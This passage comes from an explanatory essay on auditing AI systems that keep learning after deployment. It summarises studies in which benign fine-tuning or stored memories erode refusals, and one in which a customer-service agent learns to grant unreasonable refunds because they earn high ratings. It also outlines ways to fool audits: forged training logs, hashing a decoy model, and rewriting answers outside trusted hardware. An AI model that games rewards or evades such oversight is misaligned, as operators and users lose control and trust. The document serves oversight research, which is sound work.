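As a replacement, they offer cryptographic proofs that let a developer show that an update stays within a declared limit without revealing the weights. The limit can apply to the overall size of the change, the number of weights changed, or the change's rank, a measure of its complexity that is low for adapters. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the proof took about six minutes to produce on one processor core and about a hundredth of a second to check. In trials with updates that broke the declared limit, the method rejected all 500 that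 broke a rank limit, all 500 that broke a limit on the number of weights changed, and 498 of 500 that broke a size limit.

Limits on weight changes are therefore enforceable, at least for small models. Whether they are useful depends on how closely a change in the weights corresponds to a change in behaviour, and the connection is loose. Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose prediction for a typical input is

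$$100a + 0.01b$$

Adding 0.1 to $a$ raises the prediction by 10, while adding 0.1 to $b$ raises it by 0.001. The two weight changes are the same size, but the first affects the output 10,000 times as much.

Large models show the same pattern. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a coding model trained with different reinforcement learning (training by reward). The weights differed by nearly the same amount in almost all of the model's 64 layers. Swapping the first 16 or last 16 layers between the versions made almost no difference to behaviour. The middle 32 layers accounted for the whole difference in behaviour between the versions, and eight of those accounted for about half of it.

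The edit to Apple's model needed to change only four weights, so a limit on the number of changed weights may offer little protection. A limit on the overall size of the change might have caught the edit, because the new values were extreme. Shang and colleagues note that a limit on size also implies a limit on how far the outputs can move, if one knows how sensitive the model is to its weights. But the resulting bound can be very cautious, and a vendor who wanted a useful guarantee might have to set the size limit so low that the model could learn very little. Shang and colleagues recommend combining their proofs with tests of behaviour.

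### Refusing all learning

The vendor can also switch learning off, which makes a mismatch strong evidence again. This fully solves the problem and may be the best choice for a device whose task hardly changes.

Freezing a system gives up the benefits of letting it learn. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's example, a frozen CodeBot trained in January has no information about software libraries released in March. It can't learn a team's coding conventions, and it repeats a mistake even after the team has corrected it a hundred times. The vendor could fix the first problem by releasing a new version every few months, testing and hashing each one as before. The other two problems are specific to one team, so a general release won't fix them.

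For the hash check to keep working, the vendor would have to freeze memory and learned skills as well as weights. The initiative treats memory separately from continual learning, on the grounds that a person can delete a harmful note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Being able to delete notes makes memory easier to repair, but it doesn't make memory any easier to verify with a hash.

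### What hashes can still do

A hash can identify a state but can't show whether it is legitimate. Users of hosted AI models, which run on the provider's computers, often can't even identify the state they are using. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a firmware audit can cite the hash of the firmware, so anyone can later tell whether the audit applies to a particular copy. An evaluation of a hosted model usually cites only the model's name. The name refers to a combination of weights, instructions, filters, software and hardware that the provider can change at any time.

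One study tested how stable model names are by sending a fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, over two months in spring 2026. Each reply included a "system fingerprint", a code that, according to OpenAI's documentation, identifies the configuration that served the request. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no single fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8 percent of a name's replies. Even the four names that included a date, which is supposed to mark a fixed version, produced between 37 and 163 fingerprints each.

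OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what changes the fingerprint. Much of the variation may come from hardware or serving software, so the result is not evidence that the weights changed. It does show that an outsider can't use the fingerprint to confirm that a model is the one somebody tested. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that providers use attestation to sign evidence of the configuration behind each answer. For a system that keeps learning, this would let users identify the exact state that produced an answer. After the first update, they would also see that this state was no longer the one the evaluators had tested.

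Hashes still work for the parts of a learning system that should stay fixed, including the operating system, the learning program and any base model beneath an adapter. They also work for steps that always turn the same input into the same output. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend splitting model production into such steps, for example preparing the data or converting the finished file to another format, and checking each by hash. Only the training itself then needs a different kind of evidence.

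Saved copies of a changing state can also be hashed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed records that link each saved version of a model to its data sources, settings and test results. If an installation misbehaves and its owner restores last month's version, the owner can use a hash to confirm that the restored copy is the one in the record. An investigator can also use a logged hash of a batch of training data to confirm that nobody has since swapped the batch for another.

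When a system doesn't learn between updates, a hash mismatch during that time is again strong evidence of tampering. For example, a warehouse robot that learns only at night could hash its state when it finishes, and that hash would be the reference for the next day. A robot that nobody has tampered with should match it almost every time. If a check at noon finds a different hash, the probability of tampering is back to about 99 percent, on the same assumptions as before. An intruder could still avoid detection by altering the weights during the nightly update, or by giving the robot misleading examples during the day for it to learn from that night.

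## What would make a change legitimate

No check can separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones until somebody decides what "legitimate" means. The three copies all reached a weight of 0.86, one through honest learning, one through tampering and one through misleading data. An owner who cares only about outputs should accept all three or none, but one who also cares how the weight changed, or who allowed the change, has reason to treat them differently.

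### Provenance, authorisation and acceptable behaviour

The word "legitimate" runs together three conditions:

- Provenance: the declared update rule produced the new state from the recorded earlier state, using genuine data from this installation.
- Authorisation: someone entitled to permit the change did so, and the permission still applied when the change happened.
- Acceptable behaviour: the changed system stays within approved bounds, such as a maximum rate of compliance with harmful requests and a minimum score on its own task.

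Data is genuine here if the installation received it through a declared channel and nobody altered it afterwards. It doesn't have to be true or well meant. A requirement that data be honest couldn't be checked even with a complete log of updates, because the log can't show whether a customer meant a one-star rating.

Authorisation is the hardest condition to define, because nobody approves each update of a system that learns all day. Usually an operator gives standing permission, for instance to learn from customers' ratings. If that permission covers whatever the update rule produces, every update with good provenance is authorised and the condition adds almost nothing. If it covers only results that a person has looked at, a company with many installations will have far too many states to approve. A workable permission has to fall between these two and specify what the system may learn,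 from whom and for what use.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 683 papers related to agents that update their own memory, tools, workflows or weights. In its model of such an agent, the choice of which update to keep depends on an estimate of the update's usefulness and on separate evidence that it meets safety and authorisation requirements. Success on one task is evidence that a shortcut is useful, but it doesn't mean anyone has allowed the agent to use it on every task.

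Chen and colleagues also separate permission to store something from permission to act on it. An assistant may store a note that one user prefers the fastest delivery even when it costs more. If the assistant later turns this note into a general rule for placing orders, it spends other users' money on faster delivery they never said they wanted.

Permission can also lapse. The survey describes a model by Zhang and Zhang in which each grant of permission remains valid only under certain changes to the agent and has a fixed limit on what it can ever allow. An agent that has changed in other ways loses the permission, even for actions within that limit. This requirement is awkward for a system that learns, because the agent will have changed somewhat by the time it uses a permission it received months earlier.

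### Six hard cases

Suppose a shop's AI assistant learns from customer ratings, with the operator's permission. Fraudsters open accounts and give one star whenever the assistant refuses a refund, until it refunds everybody. Each rating comes through the declared channel, and the update rule processes it correctly. The change has valid provenance and authorisation, but the resulting behaviour is unacceptable.

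The result can be the same when nobody means any harm, as when mostly honest users weakened the refusals of CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds a variant in which CodeBot learns to exploit software vulnerabilities from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. Its abilities then exceed what the evaluators measured, even if its refusals haven't changed.

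A memory fault is the reverse case. Suppose a failing chip flips the last bit of one weight. No update rule produced the new state and nobody permitted it, but no output changes on any test. The owner may decide to ignore the fault, though the next one might affect a more important bit.

Suppose a robot's nightly update crashes halfway. A technician reruns it from the logged data without getting the approval that the operator requires. The robot ends up in exactly the state it should have reached. The repair is harmless and has good provenance, but it is unauthorised.

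An intruder could also restore a state the vendor approved in January, removing a safety correction made in March. The old signature would still verify, but no learning step leads from the current state back to January's, nobody authorised the rollback, and the restored system fails the vendor's revised bounds. If the owner had ordered the same rollback after a fault, it would be authorised, although the missing correction would still be a problem.

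Finally, an operator copies the state of an experienced warehouse robot into a new one, with the vendor's agreement, and tests the new robot in the warehouse where it will work. The robot passes, but its state came from another installation's data, so it lacks provenance as defined above. If the operator had skipped the test, nobody would know whether behavior learned in one building was safe in another. If the state contained notes about customers, the operator might also need their permission.

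| Case | Provenance | Authorisation | Acceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious ratings, correctly processed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest users wear down refusals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory fault with no visible effect | No | No | Yes |
| Technician reruns an update without approval | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intruder restores January's approved state | No | No | Not by current bounds |
| Operator copies and tests another robot's state | No | Yes | Yes |

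The malicious ratings fail only the behaviour condition, the technician's rerun only the authorisation condition, and the copied state only the provenance condition, so none of the three conditions follows from the other two.

The "Yes" for authorisation in the first two rows assumes that the operator has given broad standing permission. An operator could instead permit learning only while the system keeps refusing a fixed set of harmful requests, but somebody would have to keep testing whether it still refuses them.

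### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more willing to help with harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, extra safety training until neither complied with any request in a standard set of harmful ones. They then fine-tuned both on only 100 ordinary instructions and answers. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 85.7 percent in Llama and 72.4 percent in Qwen.

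Llama also lost 14 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, so the training damaged more than its refusals. But Qwen lost only three points, which suggests that general damage is not the whole explanation.

Both models degraded less when Guo and colleagues trained only an adapter. Compliance was 24.5 percent in Llama and 0.1 percent in Qwen after 100 examples, and 58.8 and 21.2 percent after 5,000. Training only an adapter therefore seems to slow the degradation but not prevent it, which is a limited benefit for a system that never stops learning.

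The fine-tuned models had apparently not forgotten which requests were harmful. In one version of Llama, replacing the final layer's activity with that of the model before fine-tuning restored 96.9 percent of its original preference for refusing. After the 100-example training, ten examples of refusals were enough to bring compliance back to zero.

Training on ordinary data doesn't always weaken a model's refusals. In control runs in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it left the refusals of three small models almost unchanged. One of them, Llama 3.1, gave answers to harmful requests that scored 1.01 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 before training on 100 ordinary examples and 1.00 afterwards. This is consistent with the results above, because Wang and colleagues used adapters. When Guo and colleagues trained an adapter on standard Llama, without the extra safety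 training, 100 examples didn't raise its compliance either. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how much of the model the training can change and how long it goes on.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals in models that process speech. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) from below 10 percent to as much as 87.12 percent. The researchers filtered the recordings rather than choosing them at random, so this result is probably closer to a worst case than to normal use.

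### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

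A learning system could pick up such data in ordinary work. For example, a coding assistant that trains on a company's old, insecure programs would be applying its declared rule to real data from that company.

The effect is real but far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, repeated both runs with a second random seed, and compared the answers to 240 prompts. One prompt began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code finished the sentence with "end the friendship", while one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

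Only two of the 12 models became clearly worse with both seeds, and these had 235 billion and 671 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found lower alignment scores in all four large models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. The subject of the training matters as well. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to between 26.8 and 34.5 percent of prompts on other subjects.

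Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that the misbehaviour appeared late, after the models had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. They conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment with careful training. This is good advice when training ends, but an installation that keeps learning has no final version, so its owner would have to keep checking for the start of misbehaviour for as long as it is in use.

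It is also unclear how easily further training repairs the damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of harmless data can reverse it, even if the data is unrelated to safety. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, initially saw the same thing. A model trained on risky financial advice recovered after about 40 examples of good advice, then stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

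Some repairs only hide the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the usual test questions, but to 22.3 percent when told to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the training data. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. A deployed system also learns from a mixture of good and bad data, so it could pass a standard test and still misbehave in situations that resemble the bad data.

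### Agents that learn from their own experience

Researchers chose the training data in the fine-tuning experiments, but an agent that learns from its own work chooses much of its data through the tasks it attempts and the lessons it keeps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to safety when such agents change their weights, memory, tools or workflows, and calls harmful change of this kind "misevolution".

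In one test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4 percent when given its notes, although its weights had not changed.

Another agent handled simulated customer service for 100 rounds. It behaved well until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. By contrast, models that retrained their own weights became less safe gradually, over 200 training steps. An inspector who samples a memory-based agent every few weeks could therefore miss the one conversation that changed it.

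Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short case histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. In one, a medical agent that had pleased earlier patients by reassuring them suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. On average, the models took the harmful shortcut in 71.8 percent of cases, and they never did so without the memories. Telling the models to treat memories only as references reduced the figure to 51.4 percent. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, these percentages don't show how often real experience would have the same effect.

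Changes to an agent's workflow can do harm even when each step looks harmless. An automatic optimiser rearranged an agent's steps to improve its scores on programming problems. In the best arrangement, the agent wrote three answers and picked one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, partly because the final step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

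*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether entirely harmless experience can make an agent less safe. Agents built on seven models completed ordinary web or household tasks and stored what they had learned. With all seven models, the agents then carried out harmful requests more often. The rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on one set of web tasks and by 3 to 12 points on household tasks.

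Stored experience adds text to the prompt, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether length alone caused the increase in harmful compliance. They replaced the experience with an equally long expansion of the agent's instructions. GPT-4o complied with 37 percent of the harmful web requests before learning, 51 percent after learning, and 38 percent with the longer instructions, so the content of the experience was evidently responsible. The researchers read through the failures and found that the memories were mostly about how to get things done, with little about when to stop.

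These agents ran on models that vendors have since replaced, and newer models may resist better. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model. An agent that saves what worked will save few examples of refusing unless it also receives requests it should refuse.

### Who sets the bounds

In the customer-service simulation, the refund delighted the customer. The behaviour was unacceptable only to the shop, so we have to decide whose view counts before we can test whether behaviour is acceptable. The vendor knows the model best, the operator knows the job, and users know what they need. A regulator can represent people who have no contract with any of them, such as pedestrians near a delivery robot.

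One way to combine their views is to let the regulator set limits that everyone else can tighten but not loosen. If the regulator lets the system comply with up to 2 percent of a set of harmful requests, the vendor 1 percent and the operator 0.5 percent, the system must stay within 0.5 percent. Nobody needs to negotiate, and a user can't undo a protection that exists for someone else.

This rule fails when a stricter limit also prevents legitimate work. Zhao and colleagues found that agents stayed safer if their memories included refusals of harmful tasks, but these agents failed at more legitimate tasks, apparently because they refused too much. A poisons clinic needs frank answers about overdoses, while the vendor may want its model to refuse all such questions. Adopting the stricter limit would let the vendor decide. In disputes like this, someone needs the final say on each kind of behaviour,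 and that should probably be whoever is accountable both for the harm of allowing it and for the harm of refusing.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the state that evaluators tested and to be evaluated again if it moved too far. People wouldn't have to agree on every behaviour, though they would have to choose the distance. The bounds also treat good and bad changes alike, so CodeBot might need a new evaluation because it had learned a team's coding conventions.

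The learning system should not be able to change its own bounds, whoever sets them. Chen and colleagues point to designs in which the evaluator that scores updates evolves together with the agent. An inspector with a perfect record of every update could then still miss the agent's drift, because the standard for choosing updates would have drifted too.

### Whether a wish for personalisation is permission

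A user who switches on personalisation has asked the system to change. That request seems to be adequate authorisation for changes that affect only that user, such as writing shorter answers or remembering a nut allergy, because the user is the obvious person to decide on them.

A user's request is weaker authorisation for a change that affects other people, because users can't give away protections that belong to others. A driver may ask a car to learn a sportier style, but the risk also falls on cyclists. In a shared home, a resident who wants a robot to remember visitors' faces can't consent for the other residents or the visitors.

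Users may also not foresee what the system will learn. CodeBot's users wanted help with particular tasks, and none of them asked for a model that refuses less often. Even an accurate memory can make a system less likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark, PS-Bench, in which true personal facts led the assistant to treat harmful requests as legitimate. Someone who tells an assistant that they work in a pharmacy has allowed it to remember the job, but probably hasn't thought about whether this should change its answers to questions about lethal doses.

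Systems can also lose track of what a user permitted. Another benchmark in the survey, AuthMemBench, keeps a remembered statement the same and varies the authority of its source. It shows that an assistant condensing its memories can keep the statement but lose whether it was a fact about the user, an observation or a standing instruction. The assistant might then treat "Ordered the cheapest flight", a record of one trip, as a rule for every trip.

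A user's wish for personalisation can reasonably be taken to authorise changes, but only for that user and within a range that the operator and regulator have already set. The user should also be able to withdraw that wish. This takes more than deleting a memory because, as Chen and colleagues point out, deletion doesn't remove the skills, rules or shared files that the agent has already derived from the memory.

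## Verifying the history of updates

Of the three conditions for a legitimate change, provenance comes closest to being something an auditor can check by calculation. The auditor has to trace the system's present state back to the approved one, update by update. This requires an update record that the operator can't rewrite and a way to confirm that the record is true.

### Chaining the hashes

Nagaraj proposes a record in which every entry depends on all the earlier ones:

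$$h_0 = H(W_0), \qquad h_t = H\big(W_t \,\|\, h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(B_t)\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, $W_t$ is the set of weights after update $t$, $B_t$ is the batch of data used for that update, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry, $h_0$, is the ordinary hash of the approved state, so the vendor's reference value is still useful. Each later entry hashes the new weights, the previous entry and the data together. If someone alters an old state, its entry and every later one change. An auditor who has kept only the latest entry can recompute the chain from the operator's records and detect a change anywhere in it.

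Nagaraj tested this on a simulated classifier with 24 weights that made ten updates. A simulated attacker added 0.01 to the weights recorded at step 3 and recomputed the chain from there. All eight entries from step 3 to step 10 changed, so the last entry no longer matched the original. The result depends only on the hash function, so it would be the same for a model of any size.

The attacker's new chain was internally consistent, and only the comparison with the original last entry exposed it. The auditor therefore has to keep the latest entry somewhere the operator can't reach, and has to receive new entries often. The operator can rewrite any history it hasn't yet sent, which is almost a year's worth if it sends one entry a year but only a day's worth if it sends one every night.

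The chain also doesn't prove that each state followed from the last by the declared rule. Suppose the one-weight model stands at 1.1 and receives the example (2, 1), which should move it to 0.86. An intruder who controls the logging program sets the weight to 0.5 and logs that value beside the same example. The chain is as valid with this entry as it would be with 0.86. Nagaraj describes a similar attack in which a firm logs the hash of a well-behaved decoy model while a different model answers its users. The entries also leave out the update rule and its settings, so a complete record would need hashes of those too.

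### Recomputing a sample of updates

An auditor can expose the false 0.5 by repeating the update, which gives 0.86 instead. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, worked out a procedure for doing this with large models. Berghoff was then at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and had in mind training at a developer, but the same steps apply to an installation:

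1. The operator saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights, at regular intervals. The operator also records which data the system used between checkpoints, the training method, its settings and its random seeds.
2. The operator hashes each item, then hashes the hashes together in groups, and repeats this until a single hash is left. This structure is a hash tree, and the operator signs the final hash, called the root.
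3. After receiving the signed root, the auditor chooses some intervals at random.
4. For each chosen interval, the operator hands over the two checkpoints, the data, and the few other hashes that the auditor needs to confirm that these items belong under the signed root.
5. The auditor repeats the training for that interval and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

If the tree joins hashes in pairs, an auditor needs only about nine extra hashes to verify one checkpoint's place among 365. The operator doesn't have to reveal the data for intervals the auditor didn't choose.

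The weakness of sampling is that it can miss things. Suppose a household robot updates every night and an auditor recomputes 36 of the year's 365 updates. If one update is false, the chance of finding it is 36/365, or about 10 percent. If ten are false, the chance of missing all of them is

$$\frac{329}{365} \times \frac{328}{364} \times \cdots \times \frac{320}{356} \approx 0.35$$

so the auditor finds at least one about 65 percent of the time. To raise this to 95 percent, the auditor would have to recompute 94 updates if ten were false, and 347 if only one was.

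Sampling therefore works best against attacks that need many false updates, but some attacks need only one. Changing four weights flipped most of the test predictions of Apple's interaction model. A 10 percent risk of exposure might still deter a company that could lose its licence, but it probably wouldn't deter an intruder whom nobody can identify.

Berghoff also points out that an operator can lie about how much training took place in an interval, for example by recording an ordinary number of steps when the system took many more on a large amount of poisoned data. Only recomputing that interval would reveal the lie. An auditor could favour intervals in which the weights or the performance changed unusually, but an attacker could falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out the change.

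A more basic difficulty is that Berghoff's procedure assumes that repeating the training gives exactly the recorded weights. On GPUs it often doesn't, because rounding can differ between runs. An auditor who insists on an exact match will therefore accuse honest operators, but accepting a near match gives dishonest operators some room to cheat.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a replay scheme that tolerates small differences. Its main purpose was to settle disputes over who owns a model. If a thief publishes a stolen model, the real owner can show how it was trained by providing the starting weights, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. A verifier then recomputes some of the steps between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues reasoned that a thief with only the final weights would have to run the training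 backwards, which they calculated would take at least as much work as training the model.

Other researchers soon found ways to make false proofs with little computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites two groups that did so, one of which found the weaknesses to be systemic. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trace the problem to the rounding errors that a verifier has to tolerate when comparing weights. A forger only has to produce a training path that passes the checks, even if training never followed it.

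An operator who wants to hide one bad update may have an even easier task than a thief, since the rest of the history is real.

Proof-of-training-data, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, is one defence against forged training logs. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, which leaves a forger fewer choices. It also tests what the model has memorised. A model in training often fits the examples it has just seen unusually well for a while, so a checkpoint should do better than expected on the batches that the log places just before it. If the operator used other data, this advantage should be missing.

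The method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that Choi and colleagues tested it only against single attacks, not combinations. Srivastava and colleagues add that the method applies only to supervised learning, in which each example comes with a correct answer, and that models may not always overfit temporarily in this way.

An installation that learns locally starts from the vendor's approved release, so its starting weights are easy to fix in advance. But nobody can fix the order of its data in advance, because the data comes from what users do. The restriction to supervised learning also excludes many systems that learn from ratings.

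### Making replay exact

If two machines produced identical weights, the auditor wouldn't have to tolerate any difference. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this for three types of NVIDIA GPU. In their method, the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. This removes most of the tiny differences between chips, but not when their results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 2.3499 and another gets 2.3501, rounding to one decimal place gives 2.3 and 2.4. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded when a result was close to a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice.

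The trainer and the auditor then each build a hash tree over their checkpoints. If the roots match, the histories are the same. If the roots differ, they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about nine comparisons for 365 checkpoints. A judge with little computing power can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is wrong. This protects the public from a dishonest trainer, and it also protects an honest trainer from a dishonest auditor.

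Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The rounding records for GPT-2 came to about 20 megabytes per training step, whereas storing its weights at every step, as a strict version of proof-of-learning would require, takes 2.78 gigabytes. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the recorded choices per step, but the trainer can't predict which ones the auditor will need.

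A dishonest trainer could try to steer the result by recording false rounding choices. But the auditor would follow them in only a few places, and the resulting models differ less than models trained on the same data in different orders. Srivastava and colleagues think the trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way, although they leave a full analysis to later work.

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use no rounding records in *Hawkeye*. They fed carefully chosen numbers into the units that multiply matrices on NVIDIA GPUs and worked out from the results how each type of chip adds and rounds. For instance, one generation adds 16 products in two stages, while a later one adds them all at once. In one example, a short calculation whose correct answer is about 0.002 gives 0.0020 on one type of GPU and 0 on another.

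They then wrote a program that reproduces these quirks on an ordinary processor. Its results matched those of the real chips bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. The operator can train at full speed without keeping extra records, because the auditor only needs to know which GPU the operator used.

So far, this works for matrix multiplication but not for complete training runs. Badash and colleagues have not yet built their program into a full model, and they say that operations such as attention, which a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other, need more reverse engineering. The program also covers only NVIDIA chips, and a phone or robot may well use a chip from another manufacturer.

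### Proofs that hide the data

Replay requires the operator to show the auditor the weights and the data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can convince the auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The operator first publishes a commitment to each input, which, like a hash, fixes the input without disclosing it. The operator then expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations that hold only if every step is right. The auditor checks the equations at random points that the operator couldn't predict. If even one number is wrong, the check will almost certainly fail.

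A proof of a training step has to cover the model's prediction, the gradient and the change in the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model because training consists of many steps, each step depends on the one before, and many involve random choices.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty by proving only adapter training, which leaves the base model unchanged. The method covers all three parts of a training step for language models with up to 13 billion weights. For the smallest model, with 3 billion weights, a step on a single example took 122 seconds to prove, plus 156 seconds for the commitments. An assistant that learned from 50 such examples a day would need almost four hours of data-centre GPU time daily. The auditor's work would take about a minute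 and a half.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proving provenance as a whole. Its proofs show that a model came from a public starting model, under a declared training program, using a dataset the developer had committed to. They can also enforce training quotas set by a policy. Akgül and colleagues conclude that such proofs are already feasible for adapter training. In a system that learns locally, the vendor's release would be the starting model, and every installation would have to produce its own proofs.

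Proofs can also let auditors learn about data without seeing it. In ZkAudit, a system covered by the survey, a developer first proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data. Auditors can later request the result of any function they choose. In the case of the shop assistant that fraudsters trained to refund everybody, an auditor might ask what share of the ratings came from accounts less than a week old. The answer could reveal the attack without exposing any customer's rating.

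The newest method, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), is fast because it leaves the training out of the proof, so the computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. The operator commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the operator proves how well the model scored on them. The operator can't tune the model to the test, because the weights were fixed before the auditor chose it.

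| What the operator proves | Weights in the model | Time for commitments | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training step of an image classifier (Kaizen, 2024) | 10 million | 218 s | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| One adapter-training step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 156 to 554 s | 122 to 249 s | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
| One test score of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 138 to 206 s | 41 to 59 s | 0.4 s |

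The figure in the last row is probably too low for a real audit, because Liang and colleagues timed the model's operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the times. They also prove the score of a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers, and this copy may behave slightly differently from the original.

The method is a private way to test present behaviour and doesn't verify a history, although its name refers to a proof of training. The three copies that reached 0.86 by honest learning, tampering and misleading data would all get the same score and the same valid proof. An installation would also have to commit to its weights again after every update.

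### Training inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signature. Nagaraj proposes running the learning program and the model that answers users inside a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a processor. After each update, the hardware signs hashes of the old weights, the change and the batch of data. If the auditor has also verified the learning program by attestation, the signature is evidence that this program made this change from this data, and nobody has to repeat the training or see the data to check it.

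Training in such an environment is slower than normal training, as Srivastava and colleagues point out, but the operator doesn't have to prove every multiplication. For large models that update often, this is probably the only one of these methods that could cover every update with acceptable overhead.

According to Nagaraj, the guarantee depends on three assumptions. The hardware must measure the weights correctly and keep its signing key secret. The auditor must reject every unsigned answer. And nobody may alter the answers between the protected region and the user. If the last assumption fails, an operator could run an approved assistant inside the protected region and add a program outside it that rewrites the assistant's refusals. The hardware's signatures would all be valid, but users would be talking to a system that nobody had approved.

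The key is harder to keep secret in a local learner than in a data centre. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. The owner of a household robot can take it apart in private and spend months on it, and may want to, for example to remove a restriction. A vendor can limit the damage by giving each robot its own key, so that someone who steals a key can forge only that robot's history.

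Trusted hardware also can't verify that the data was genuine before it arrived. If someone feeds false images into the cable between a robot's camera and its processor, the hardware will sign the hash of those images. Berghoff suggests extending the protection to the transmission of sensor data, which for a robot would mean cameras and microphones that sign what they record.

Operators without suitable hardware can sign a description of the training instead. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that developers record the data, code, settings and type of machine used for each training run, and sign this record together with the hash of the resulting model. An automatic gate then admits, quarantines or blocks the model depending on the evidence. Signing takes very little computation, so even a weak device could do it after every update. But the signature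 shows only who made the claims and which file they refer to. If the party under audit is the one signing, the main benefit is that it can't later deny having made the claims.

### Inferring ancestry without a log

When there is no log, or nobody trusts it, the method in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) can be used to infer from the weights alone whether two models have a common ancestor. A language model is a series of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers it receives. Each block contains grids of weights that act one after another, and multiplying these grids together gives a single square grid. Training produces a similar pattern along the diagonal of this grid in every model, so the method subtracts that pattern. The remainder is particular to one model and largely survives further training.

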